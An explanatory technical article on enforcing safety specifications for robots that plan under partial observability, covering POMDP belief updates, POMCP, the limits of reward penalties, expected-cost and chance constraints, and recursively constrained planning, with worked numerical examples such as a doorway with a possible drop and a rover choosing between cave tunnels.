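# Enforcing safety specifications when robots plan under partial observability

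## Planning for a robot that cannot see its full state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts without seeing the full state of the world. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965. Operations researchers developed it, and artificial intelligence and robotics researchers later adopted it as a standard way to model a machine with noisy sensors and unreliable motion. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot sometimes stays put when it should move or mistakes a corridor for a corner. It can be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of the building and still not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

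A planner for such a robot normally maximises expected reward, which is an average and does not limit how often the robot will hit something. People who put robots near stairs, traffic or patients usually also want a specification, which defines exactly which runs of the robot are acceptable, and some assurance that the robot will meet it. These assurances vary considerably in strength, and each depends on assumptions about the sensors, the model or past data. Nearly all of them start by modelling the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

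### The model

A POMDP has six parts, usually written (S, A, O, T, Z, R). In our running example, a robot stands in front of a doorway that may have a drop, such as an open stairwell, on the other side.

- S is the set of states. In the example, a state records whether there is a drop, and whether the robot is still in front of the doorway, safely through it, or at the bottom of the stairwell.
- A is the set of actions: look, cross, or turn back.
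- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Looking changes nothing. Crossing takes the robot through the doorway, or down the drop if there is one.
- O is the set of observations, here a "clear" reading and a "drop" reading.
- Z is the observation function. Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The robot's sensor is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a drop.
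- R is the reward function, which attaches a number to each action in each state: something positive for getting through, something negative for falling, perhaps a small charge for each look.

Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. If the robot can see the state directly, O and Z are unnecessary and the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

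### History, belief and the update

The robot does have its history, the list of actions it has taken and observations it has received. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the history. Because the history grows without limit, planners usually replace it with a belief, written b, which gives each state s its probability b(s) given that history. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a correctly computed belief as a sufficient statistic, meaning that further details of the past add no information about the present state. A policy can therefore choose actions from the belief alone. The belief is computed using T and Z, so mistakes in either can make it wrong.

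The belief support is the set of states to which the belief assigns nonzero probability. It shows which states are still possible but not how likely each one is.

After taking action a and observing o, the robot computes its new belief b′ from the old one by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of that observation, makes the results add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, of which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts out equally likely to be on any of those three and moves east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west. It stays put if a move would take it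 off the end of the row. If it then does not see the goal, that observation changes its belief to 0.1 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth.

In the doorway example, nothing moves until the robot crosses, so only observations change the probability of a drop. Suppose that probability starts at 0.1 and the first reading is "clear". Either there is a drop and the sensor is wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or there is no drop and the sensor is right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability of a drop is now 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.012. A second "clear" reading lowers it to about 0.0014. If the first reading had been "drop", both products would have been 0.09 and the probability would have risen only to 0.5, lower than many people expect from a sensor that is right 90% of the time.

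The odds of a drop start at 1 to 9. Each "clear" reading divides them by nine, and each "drop" reading multiplies them by nine. This calculation assumes that errors are independent from one reading to the next. But a shiny floor that causes one wrong reading will probably cause another, so a second reading of that floor provides much less evidence than the formula implies.

The support has not changed. It still contains a drop after two "clear" readings, and would after two hundred, because a drop remains possible.

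### Planning before the run and during it

An offline planner computes a complete policy before the robot sets off. Kaelbling and colleagues work backwards, finding the best action for every belief when one step remains, then when two remain, and so on. There are infinitely many beliefs, but a fixed number of steps allows only finitely many policy trees (plans that branch on each possible observation). The value of each tree is a linear function of the belief, and the best achievable value at each belief is the maximum of these functions.

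In their test case, now a standard one, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After each opening, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and the game continues. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the quieter side.

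If V trees are worth keeping at one stage, the next stage has |A| · V^|O| candidates, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations. Most problems are harder than the tiger problem, and even there three trees grow into 27 before pruning reduces them to five. Online planning avoids most of this work by computing the next action from the current belief during execution. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) describes a cycle in which the robot plans from its current belief, acts, observes, updates the belief and plans again. The planner needs to consider only the situations that could follow from the current belief. The drawback for anyone who wants a guarantee is that there is no finished policy for an engineer to check before the robot leaves the laboratory.

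Online planning now scales to much larger problems. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Think Fast and Far* that existing planners tend to do poorly beyond about 15 steps of lookahead. Their own planner handles tasks that need up to 3,000 steps, in state spaces of up to 35 dimensions, and they have run it on a physical mobile manipulator. They compare it with planners including POMCP, which is the basis of much of the work on safe online planning.

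### POMCP

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP). POMCP can plan using a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a randomly drawn next state, observation and reward, so the functions T and Z do not need to be written out.

The planner builds a tree in which each node is a history h. The node stores the number of simulated runs that have passed through it, N(h), their average return, V(h), and a collection of particles. A particle is one sampled state, and the collection approximates the belief. Sheng and colleagues break the search into four phases, which the planner repeats until it runs out of time or reaches a set number of runs:

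1. Selection. Draw one state at random from the particles at the root, and treat it as the true state for this run. After one "clear" reading at the doorway, about 12 draws in 1,000 would contain a drop.
2. Expansion. When the run reaches a leaf of the tree, add a child node for every action.
3. Simulation. Inside the tree, choose the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha)), where ha is the history h followed by a. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has seldom tried, and the constant c sets its size. Beyond the tree, follow a simple rule such as picking actions at random, down to a fixed depth.
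4. Backpropagation. Carry the total reward of the run back up the path, updating the counts and averages on the way.

When the search ends, the robot takes the action with the highest average. The planner then keeps only the branch of the tree that matches the real observation, and the top node of that branch becomes the new root.

Silver and Veness update the particles by trial and error. They draw a particle, simulate the action the robot took, and keep the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. If there are 1,000 particles at the doorway and 100 of them have a drop, about 10 of those remain after a "clear" reading, along with about 810 of the others. The share with a drop is then 10 in 820, the same 0.012 that Bayes' rule gives. With more particles the approximation approaches the true belief, but a finite collection can lose a rare state altogether. If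 a drop has probability 0.0014, a sample of 1,000 particles will contain no drop about a quarter of the time.

Silver and Veness prove that, if the belief is correct, POMCP's estimated values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. They also show that the method works on very large problems, including a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states in which the player sees only what is in its line of sight. But the optimal values are those of the highest expected reward, so even with unlimited time and an exact belief, POMCP would be only as safe as the reward function made it.

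### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

The natural way to discourage accidents is to penalize them in the reward function. In the Pac-Man problem, dying gives a reward of −100 and eating a food pellet gives 10, so one death cancels out ten pellets. *REBA* (2026), a framework for online planning in continuous POMDPs, trains some of its comparison methods on a navigation task with rewards of 50 for reaching the goal, −1 per step and −100 for entering an unsafe state.

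Suppose the robot in the doorway example receives 50 for getting through, −100 for falling, −1 for each look and 0 for turning back, with no discounting. The best policy is to look, and to cross as soon as "clear" readings outnumber "drop" readings by one. The robot then crosses with a 1.2% probability of falling. If the penalty for falling is ten times larger, the best policy waits for a lead of two, which lowers the probability to 0.14%. The larger penalty makes the robot more careful, and 0.14% may be acceptable, but nobody chose that figure. It results from a trade-off between the penalty for falling, the reward for getting through and the penalty for looking, and it can change when any of them does.

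The risk that the best policy accepts also depends on the sensor. In the tiger problem, a lead of two leaves a 3% probability of opening the wrong door. Kaelbling and colleagues also solved the problem with the same penalty of 100 but with hearing that is right only 65% of the time. The best policy then waits for a lead of five, which leaves a probability of about 4.3% of opening the wrong door.

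Sheng and colleagues give a stark example of this trade-off. Their robot crosses a slippery grid on which each move overshoots by one cell with probability 0.2. It receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the flag and penalties of 1 for each step and 5 for hitting an obstacle. In one run shown in the paper, POMCP takes the robot straight along the top row and into an obstacle. A collision carries the same penalty as five steps, so the planner gains little by going around.

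Surely, then, the designer should have set a higher price? For robots that see their state, this reply has some theory behind it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) asks when a constant penalty yields controllers that are both safe and optimal, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient size. If the robot pays C at every step after a violation, every safe action outranks every unsafe one as long as

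C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards, and H is the number of steps within which a violation must occur once it is unavoidable. The proof depends on sorting actions into safe and unsafe ones, which often fails when the state is hidden. Crossing the doorway, for example, ends in a fall with probability p, so it fits neither category. If getting through earns a reward g and a fall incurs a penalty P, crossing is better than turning back whenever P/g is less than (1 − p)/p. That threshold is 9 before any reading, 81 after one "clear" reading and 729 after two. For any finite penalty the designer picks, enough "clear" readings will make crossing the better choice.

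Even where a sufficient penalty exists, it is hard to find. In a small chain of states in *ROSARL* (2023), the agent heads straight into the unsafe state if the penalty for it is 1, but goes to the goal if the penalty is above 2. The necessary penalty depends on how much control the agent has over its moves and on the size of the problem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds that the right weight for a collision depends on how well the car already drives. If the weight is high at the start of training, when the car still crashes often, the car learns to stay parked. As the driving improves, the weight generally has to rise. A designer can't avoid the problem by choosing an enormous penalty. *REBA* keeps its rewards around 100 because larger ones would destabilise learning, and *CSPO* (2026), which is about safe reinforcement learning, warns that large penalty coefficients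 can make behaviour overly conservative.

In some cases, no penalty gives the right answer either. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) describes a choice among three actions where the permitted probability of failure is 0.004 times the reward. With any penalty below 125, the highest-scoring action breaks the limit. With any penalty above 125, it is the most cautious of the three. The action the designer wants, which is the most rewarding one within the limit, never scores highest.

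Suppose three routes have rewards of 0, 4 and 10 and failure probabilities of 0, 0.05 and 0.1, and the designer will accept a failure probability of at most 0.05. The middle route is the best permitted one, but no penalty M for failure will make the robot choose it, because its score of 4 − 0.05M beats the first route only if M is below 80 and the third only if M is above 120. A robot that could toss a coin between the first and third routes would do better still, with an average reward of 5 at the same overall risk, but engineers often want a robot whose plan they can predict. Undurti and How (2010), in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, found that large penalties gave poor solutions in a fairly simple planning problem for teams of first responders.

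*Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) gives an example in which a robot can pick up a cup with either hand. The left hand succeeds with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.85, and either hand hits the shelf with probability 0.1. Any reward for the cup and any penalty for the shelf will favour the left hand, because it is more successful and, on average, just as safe. But the robot is also required to be more than 80% sure of holding the cup and less than 20% likely to have hit the shelf after every possible observation. If it uses the left hand and then sees no cup, the probability of a collision is 28%. Only the right hand meets the requirement. The example shows that a designer can want something, here confidence after each observation, that no weighting of cup against shelf will express.

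Ayton and Williams explain the difficulty of using penalties to meet a definite limit on the probability of failure. The only way to know whether a policy obtained from a penalty respects the limit is to compute that policy's probability of failure. Since no method predicts a suitable penalty, the designer has to solve the problem repeatedly with different ones. The designer has to compute the probability anyway, so they might as well include the limit in the problem from the start.

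### Bounds from past errors

All the probabilities so far came from the model. But nobody has a reliable model for some things that matter to safety, such as where a pedestrian will be one second from now. Conformal prediction instead uses past errors to bound the predictor's error, whatever distribution the errors come from and however poor the predictor is.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, state the basic rule. Collect k past errors, for instance the distances in metres between where a predictor placed pedestrians and where they really were. Sort them from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable failure rate δ. The bound is the error at rank

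r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that it and the past errors are independent draws from the same distribution.

With 19 past errors and a failure rate of 5%, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the bound is the largest past error. If that error was 0.6 metres, the robot stays out of a circle of radius 0.6 metres around each predicted position. The new error is as likely as any of the 19 old ones to be the largest of the 20, so it exceeds all the others at most one time in 20. With 18 past errors, the rank is still 19, which is more than the number of errors, so the bound is infinite. With 99, the bound is the 95th smallest error, so the four largest errors no longer set the circle's radius.

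The 95% is an average over both the new error and the random draw of the sample. Some sets of 19 contain no large error and give a bound that is too small. For a continuous distribution, about 13.5% of sets of 19 produce a bound that new errors exceed more than a tenth of the time. The assumption of a common distribution is a more serious problem for a robot, because people may walk differently once it starts moving among them. An adaptive version widens the bound after a miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so the long-run share of misses settles near the chosen rate even when the distribution drifts.

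### The kinds of requirement

Researchers use four main kinds of requirement instead of a penalty alone. A limit on expected cost caps the average amount of something undesirable, such as collisions or time spent close to people, while the planner maximises reward separately. A chance constraint limits the probability that the robot ever fails during a run. An almost-sure reach-avoid specification requires the robot to reach a goal state with probability one and an unsafe state with probability zero. The robot can satisfy this only from a winning region, which is a set of belief supports from which some policy succeeds. A specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements over time, can also require order and repetition, such as visiting two rooms infinitely often while never entering a third.

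## Limits on expected cost

A constrained POMDP adds a cost function and a bound to the usual model. The cost function C gives each action in each state a cost of zero or more, separate from its reward. Starting from the initial belief b₀, the planner looks for a policy π that solves

maximise V_R^π(b₀) subject to V_C^π(b₀) ≤ ĉ

where V_R is the expected sum of discounted rewards, V_C is the expected sum of discounted costs, and ĉ is the bound. A problem can have several costs, each with its own bound. The designer now states how much cost is acceptable and no longer has to decide how much reward would make up for it.

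*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives figures for a small grid with unsafe cells and noisy observations. With no limit, a near-optimal policy earns a reward of 3.898 at an expected cost of 1.302. With a limit of about 0.692, the reward falls to 3.426. An agent that could see its state would earn 4.162 under the same limit, so in this problem poor sensing reduces the reward more than the limit does.

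### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An ordinary POMDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained one may not. For example, the previous section's three routes have rewards of 0, 4 and 10 and failure probabilities of 0, 0.05 and 0.1. If each failure costs 1, those probabilities are also the expected costs. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first and third routes gives an expected reward of 5, compared with 4 for the middle route, at the same expected cost of 0.05.

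*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) uses this idea in a planner for robots that observe their full state. The planner discards any option that a mixture of others beats, such as the middle route here. From the remaining options, it takes the two whose costs are closest to the bound ĉ, c_l below and c_h above, and picks the costlier one with probability (ĉ − c_l) / (c_h − c_l). A problem with K costs needs a random choice at no more than K points, so a problem with one cost needs at most one.

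Randomising can make a robot behave oddly. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But finding the best policy that doesn't randomise is NP-hard even when the agent sees its state, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The paper's method finds near-optimal policies of this kind in polynomial time.

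### Adjusting the price during the search

The previous section described a designer who has to try one penalty after another until the resulting policy respects the limit. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, build that trial and error into the planner. Their method, cost-constrained POMCP (CC-POMCP), keeps two averages for each action in the search tree, one of reward and one of cost. During the search it chooses the action with the highest value of

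Q_R(h, a) − λ Q_C(h, a) + the usual bonus for actions seldom tried

where λ is a price on cost. After each simulated run, it changes the price:

λ ← λ + α (Q_C(h₀, a) − ĉ)

Here h₀ is the root of the tree, a is the action that currently looks best there, and α is a step size. This procedure, called dual ascent, raises the Lagrange multiplier if that action's expected cost is over the bound and lowers it if the expected cost is under the bound.

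Suppose the bound on expected cost for the three routes is 0.05. At a penalty of 90 per unit of cost, the third route has the highest score, 10 − 9 = 1, but its cost of 0.1 exceeds the bound, so the penalty rises. At 110, the first route has the highest score, 0, and the penalty falls. The penalty settles near 100, where those two routes tie. The planner then randomises between them in the proportion that brings the expected cost to 0.05.

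Lee and colleagues prove that the quantity this search minimises is a convex function of the Lagrange multiplier, so descent with small enough steps converges to the optimal multiplier. They also show that if some policy keeps expected cost below its limit by a margin τ, the multiplier never needs to exceed (R_max − R_min) / (τ(1 − γ)), where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards.

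Ordinary POMCP can exceed the bound even if it cuts off every branch whose estimated cost is too high. Lee and colleagues tested this simpler method on RockSample, in which a simulated Mars rover has to collect good rocks from a grid and leave. Sensing a rock has a cost of 1, as does any action with a negative reward, and the bound is 1. Early in the search, the estimated cost of nearly every action is over the bound because the simulated runs continue with poor choices. The planner therefore rejected every action and fell back on random ones, and its average cost was 12.74 on a five-by-five grid. CC-POMCP kept the average at 0.79 and also stayed within the bound on a version with more than seven million states.

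But the proof applies only to a search that runs for ever. In a version of the video game Pong in which straying from the centre incurs a cost, CC-POMCP met a bound of 50, with an average cost of 49.95, but exceeded a bound of 20, with an average cost of 25.36.

Another problem is that a single penalty weight on cost for the whole tree makes the search either cautious everywhere or bold everywhere, while the best plan may be cautious now and bold later, once the robot knows more. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, give each history its own weight and its own remaining budget. In a constrained version of the tiger problem, the share of runs that went over budget fell from 59% to 27%, though the average reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. In a navigation problem where the robot must find out where it is before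 heading for the goal, the share fell from 10% to 2%. In a carbon-storage problem with a budget of zero, the share did not improve, going from 8 runs in 10 to 9 in 10.

In the tiger problem, the original planner's average cost was 0.66, below the budget of 0.9. It therefore met the constraint as written, even though more than half of its runs exceeded the budget.

### The cave

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how an optimal policy can exploit the fact that a bound on expected cost limits only the average. A rover has to get through a cave by one of two tunnels, with an expected cost of at most 5. Tunnel A contains rocks with probability 0.5, and driving over them damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. If the rover heads for tunnel A, it first gets a reading from a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Going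 through A earns a reward of 12. Committing to tunnel B at the outset earns 10 at a cost of 5. Rewards and costs are not discounted.

After a "rocky" reading, the probability of rocks is 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A is 8. After a "clear" reading, the probability is 0.2 and the expected cost is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that always enters tunnel A has an expected cost of

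0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

which meets the bound. Since this policy earns 12, it is optimal. The rover drives into a tunnel that is probably full of rocks, even though it could still turn to B at an expected cost within the bound. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". It comes from the definition of the problem, so a better algorithm would not remove it. Nor would a ban on coin tosses, because this policy never tosses one.

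If the rover plans again after the "rocky" reading, its bound is still 5 because it has incurred no cost yet. Tunnel A's expected cost of 8 exceeds that bound, so the rover switches to B, even though the first plan had already accounted for this reading.

Replanning does not make up for the original choice either. By the time the rover turns away from A, it has already lost the reward of 10 it would have earned by choosing B at the start. Ho and colleagues tested this with an 85% sensor, and a planner that recomputed its policy at every step earned 6.12 on average.

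An online planner replans as it acts, so its behaviour here depends on how it updates the bound. Lee and colleagues' analysis sets the next bound to the current policy's expected cost from the new history onwards. After a "rocky" reading, this bound is 8 and the rover drives on. Their pseudocode instead subtracts the expected cost of the last action from the previous bound, which leaves 5, and the rover turns away. Kurečka and colleagues criticise CC-POMCP's update for a different reason. They argue that the update can lead to a policy that breaks the constraint even when the search has already found a safe one.

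### The failure of Bellman's principle

Planners usually work backwards from the end of a task, relying on Bellman's principle that an optimal policy is also optimal from every later state it can reach. The principle fails in the cave example because whether the rover may enter tunnel A after a "rocky" reading depends on what it would have done after a "clear" reading, and at what cost.

Moshe Haviv found the same problem in 1996 for decision-makers that see their state, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) goes through his example. A process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, averaged over all possible outcomes. With probability 1/2, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a safer option that earns $10 a step and one that earns $20 a step but spends 10% of the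 time in bad states. The $20 option is within the limit by itself, but it would bring the overall average to 15%. The agent therefore has to take the $10 option because of the time it would have spent in bad states if it had entered the other region.

Chong and colleagues prove that a form of the principle holds if the bound changes along the way. The optimal policy stays optimal at each later state, but for a new bound set by what the other branches leave unused. In the cave, the bound after a "rocky" reading is (5 − 0.5 × 2) / 0.5 = 8. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and give their own example. A person wants to limit the chance of going broke and is very unlikely to win the lottery. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy after a win is to squander the money, because such a rare event hardly affects the average.

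### A bound at every belief

Ho and colleagues' remedy is the recursively constrained POMDP, in which the bound applies at every belief that the robot can reach. Each history h has its own remaining budget d(h), which starts at ĉ and changes with each action:

d(hₜ₊₁) = (d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ

After each action, the planner subtracts the action's expected cost under the current belief, C(bₜ, aₜ), from the budget and divides the remainder by the discount factor γ to express it in the next step's terms. With a budget of 5, an expected cost of 1 and γ = 0.9, the next budget is 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4. From each belief onwards, the policy's expected cost must not exceed the remaining budget.

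After a "rocky" reading, the rover has a budget of 5, so it cannot take tunnel A, which costs 8. Going to look at A now helps only half the time, so the best policy is to take B from the start, for a reward of 10.

Choosing between actions at random no longer helps under the recursive bound. With a single bound, a low-cost action can offset a high-cost one in the average. The recursive bound has to hold at all the later beliefs each action leads to, so every action in the mixture must be acceptable by itself. The robot therefore does at least as well by always taking the one with the highest expected reward. Bellman's principle also holds again, provided that the planner treats the belief and the remaining budget together as the state.

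A limit on expected cost still lets the robot take risks when it is uncertain about its surroundings. A rover with a budget of 5 may enter tunnel A after a "clear" reading, even though one time in five it will hit rocks and incur a cost of 10. The budget then falls by the expected cost of 2, whether or not the rover hits rocks. A limit on the worst-case cost would rule out tunnel A altogether, and in Haviv's example it would leave no acceptable policy.

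Ho and colleagues compare their algorithm, ARCS, with CGCP, an existing solver for constrained POMDPs. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the remaining budget fell below zero. In this tiger problem, listening costs 1 each time. The tunnels problem is a larger version of the cave.

| Problem (bound) | CGCP | CGCP, replanning at each step | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
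| Cave (5) | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger (3) | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid (1) | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid (1) | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Tunnels (1) | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The percentages show that self-destruction is common and that replanning reduces it but does not reliably eliminate it. However, CGCP was never meant to follow the rule they test, and its average costs were close to or below the bound in all five problems. Compared with plain CGCP, ARCS gets 2% less reward on the smaller RockSample grid and 39% less on the larger one, and its losses in the cave and the tunnels fall between those figures. In the tiger problem, where both averages are negative, it scores about 4 points lower. Some of these losses probably come from the algorithm rather than the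 stricter rule. When Ho and colleagues raised the bound to 1,000, so that it no longer mattered, ARCS guaranteed a reward of only 14.9 on the smaller grid after five minutes, against 23.9 for a standard POMDP solver. ARCS may also run forever without finding a policy, but any policy it returns when it finishes respects the bound at every belief.

Requiring safety at every step can also forbid too much. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives a two-step example in which the agent needs a safety score of at least ½. One action leads with equal probability to a state where the score and reward are both 1 or to a state where both are 0. The other action gives a score of 1 and no reward. If the agent has to meet the requirement only on average, it takes the first action and has an expected reward of ½. If it has to meet the requirement at each step, it must take the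 second action and gets no reward, because nothing it could do in the bad state would meet the requirement. Chong and colleagues would fault the requirement, since they argue that a constraint should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect.

### When an average is the right limit

Limiting the average cost makes sense when costs add up over many runs and someone pays the total. A company with a hundred rovers and a yearly budget for wheels can accept the cave policy. Half of its rovers take more damage than the bound and half take less, so the company spends what it planned. Each trip also earns 12 instead of 10. The same reasoning applies to a warehouse's electricity. But the cave policy is bad for a single rover on Mars with no spare wheels.

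A limit on expected energy use does not ensure that a robot's battery lasts through each run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) instead requires the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every moment, with probability one. A policy that meets a limit on expected cost can exceed this budget by any amount. A deterministic policy that tracks its total cost so far can be optimal, but finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the problem includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The agent in this setting also observes each cost as it arises. A battery gauge provides this information for energy, but a rover may not know that it has just damaged a wheel.

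Limits on expected cost are least suited to collisions, because one run with ten collisions counts the same as ten runs with one each. Discounting also gives late collisions less weight. With γ = 0.95, a collision at step 50 counts for only 0.077, so a bound of 0.05 would allow a 65% chance of one. Within a single belief, the expected cost can also be low despite a small chance of disaster. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) therefore replaces an action's expected cost with its average cost over the worst fraction of the belief. At the doorway, after two "clear" readings, a fall with a cost of 100 has an expected cost of 0.14, but the average over the worst 1% of the belief is about 14.

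If each run ends at the first collision and there is no discounting, the expected number of collisions equals the probability of a collision, so the limit becomes a chance constraint. However, it still applies only to the average risk over possible sensor readings. A robot with a limit of 5% could accept a risk of 8% after one reading because another, equally likely reading would have left it with a risk of 2%.

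## Limits on the probability of failure

A chance-constrained POMDP replaces the cost function with a set of failures and a number Δ, the highest acceptable probability that a run contains any of them. The planner looks for a policy π that solves

maximise V_R^π(b₀) subject to er(b₀, π) ≤ Δ

where er(b₀, π) is the execution risk, the probability that a robot starting from belief b₀ and following π fails at least once. Late failures count as much as early ones, and a run with ten collisions counts the same as a run with one. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, note that industries such as aviation often state their safety requirements as a target failure probability, so the designer may know Δ before planning begins.

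### How risk builds up

If a robot has a 10% chance of failing now and, provided it survives, a 10% chance of failing later, its total risk is 19%, because it reaches the second danger only nine times in ten. The general rule is

er(b, π) = r + (1 − r) · Σₒ wₒ · er(b′ₒ, π)

Here r is the probability that the next action causes a failure. The planner computes r by adding up the belief's probabilities for all the states where that action causes a failure. If the robot survives, it receives observation o with probability wₒ and continues from the new belief b′ₒ.

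A robot that is still driving has not fallen down the stairs, so the planner must remove the failed states from the belief and rescale the probabilities of the rest before the next step. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, left this correction out in a simulated field of tiny obstacles. The search ended up rejecting every action, even standing still, because it kept updating particles that had already crashed.

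At the doorway, looking carries no risk. A "clear" reading has probability 0.82 and leaves a 0.0122 chance of a drop, while a "drop" reading has probability 0.18 and leaves a 0.5 chance. If the robot looks once, crosses after "clear" and turns back after "drop", its execution risk is 0.82 × 0.0122 ≈ 0.01. If it crosses after either reading, the "drop" branch adds 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, for a total of 0.1, the same risk as crossing with no sensor.

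The second policy meets a limit of 0.1, even though after a "drop" reading it sends the robot through the doorway with a 0.5 probability of falling. If the reward function has no separate penalty for falling, this policy is also the better of the two, because the robot gets through with probability 0.9 instead of 0.81.

### The whole run, each step or each belief

As with the rover in the cave, the remedy is to apply the limit at every belief the robot reaches, instead of only at the start. After a "drop" reading, crossing has a risk of 0.5, so a robot with a limit of 0.1 has to look again or turn back. The same limit is also stricter when it applies at every belief. A plan to cross after one "clear" reading just meets a limit of 0.01 at the start, but the risk is 0.012 once the robot has that reading, so it needs a second "clear" reading before it can cross.

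Planners for robots among moving obstacles often limit the collision risk at each time step rather than over the whole run. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) and *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) both do this. If a robot's risk is at a 1% limit at each of 50 steps, its risk for the whole run can be anything from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if a single hidden fact, such as a misjudged position, would cause a collision at every step or at none. It is about 39% if collisions at different steps are independent, and 50% if a collision at one step rules out a collision at any other.

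A limit on the run can also turn into a limit on each step by accident. An online planner might look 20 steps ahead with a limit of 1%, take one action, and then plan again with a fresh 1%. Nothing stops it from spending the full 1% every time. To keep the original limit, it has to carry forward only the risk it has not yet used. After the robot survives an action with risk r, the average risk over its possible next beliefs must be at most

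(Δ − r) / (1 − r)

With a limit of 0.1 and a first action that has a risk of 0.04, this leaves 0.06 / 0.96 = 0.0625.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that a limit on the probability of failure over a whole run becomes harder to meet as the planner looks further ahead. A robot that survives each step with probability 0.99 meets an 80% survival requirement over 22 steps, but not over 23. They propose loosening the threshold as the horizon grows. This helps when the horizon is only a setting in the planner. But if the task itself lasts longer, the robot has more chances to fail, and an engineer who wants it to come back intact will want each step to be safer.

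### Pruning by risk

*RAO\** (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) introduced a search algorithm of the same name that finds the best non-random policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm builds a tree of the beliefs the robot could reach and uses two optimistic estimates to decide where to search. One never underestimates the reward still available from a belief, and the other never overestimates the risk.

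The optimistic risk estimate allows the search to discard branches early. If the robot takes an action with risk r, then the risk from the i-th belief that could follow must satisfy

er(b′ᵢ) ≤ [ (Δ − r) / (1 − r) − Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ ℓⱼ ] / wᵢ

where ℓⱼ is the lowest risk that the planner can expect from each of the other beliefs. If even the optimistic estimate for b′ᵢ is above this ceiling, the branch cannot be part of any acceptable policy.

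If the run at the doorway has a failure limit of 0.05 and the robot looks once, the search can rule out crossing after a "drop" reading without exploring the "clear" side. The robot can always turn back after a "clear" reading, so the lowest risk on that side is zero. A "drop" reading has probability 0.18, so the risk after it can be at most 0.05 / 0.18 = 0.28. Crossing after that reading has a risk of 0.5, which exceeds this limit.

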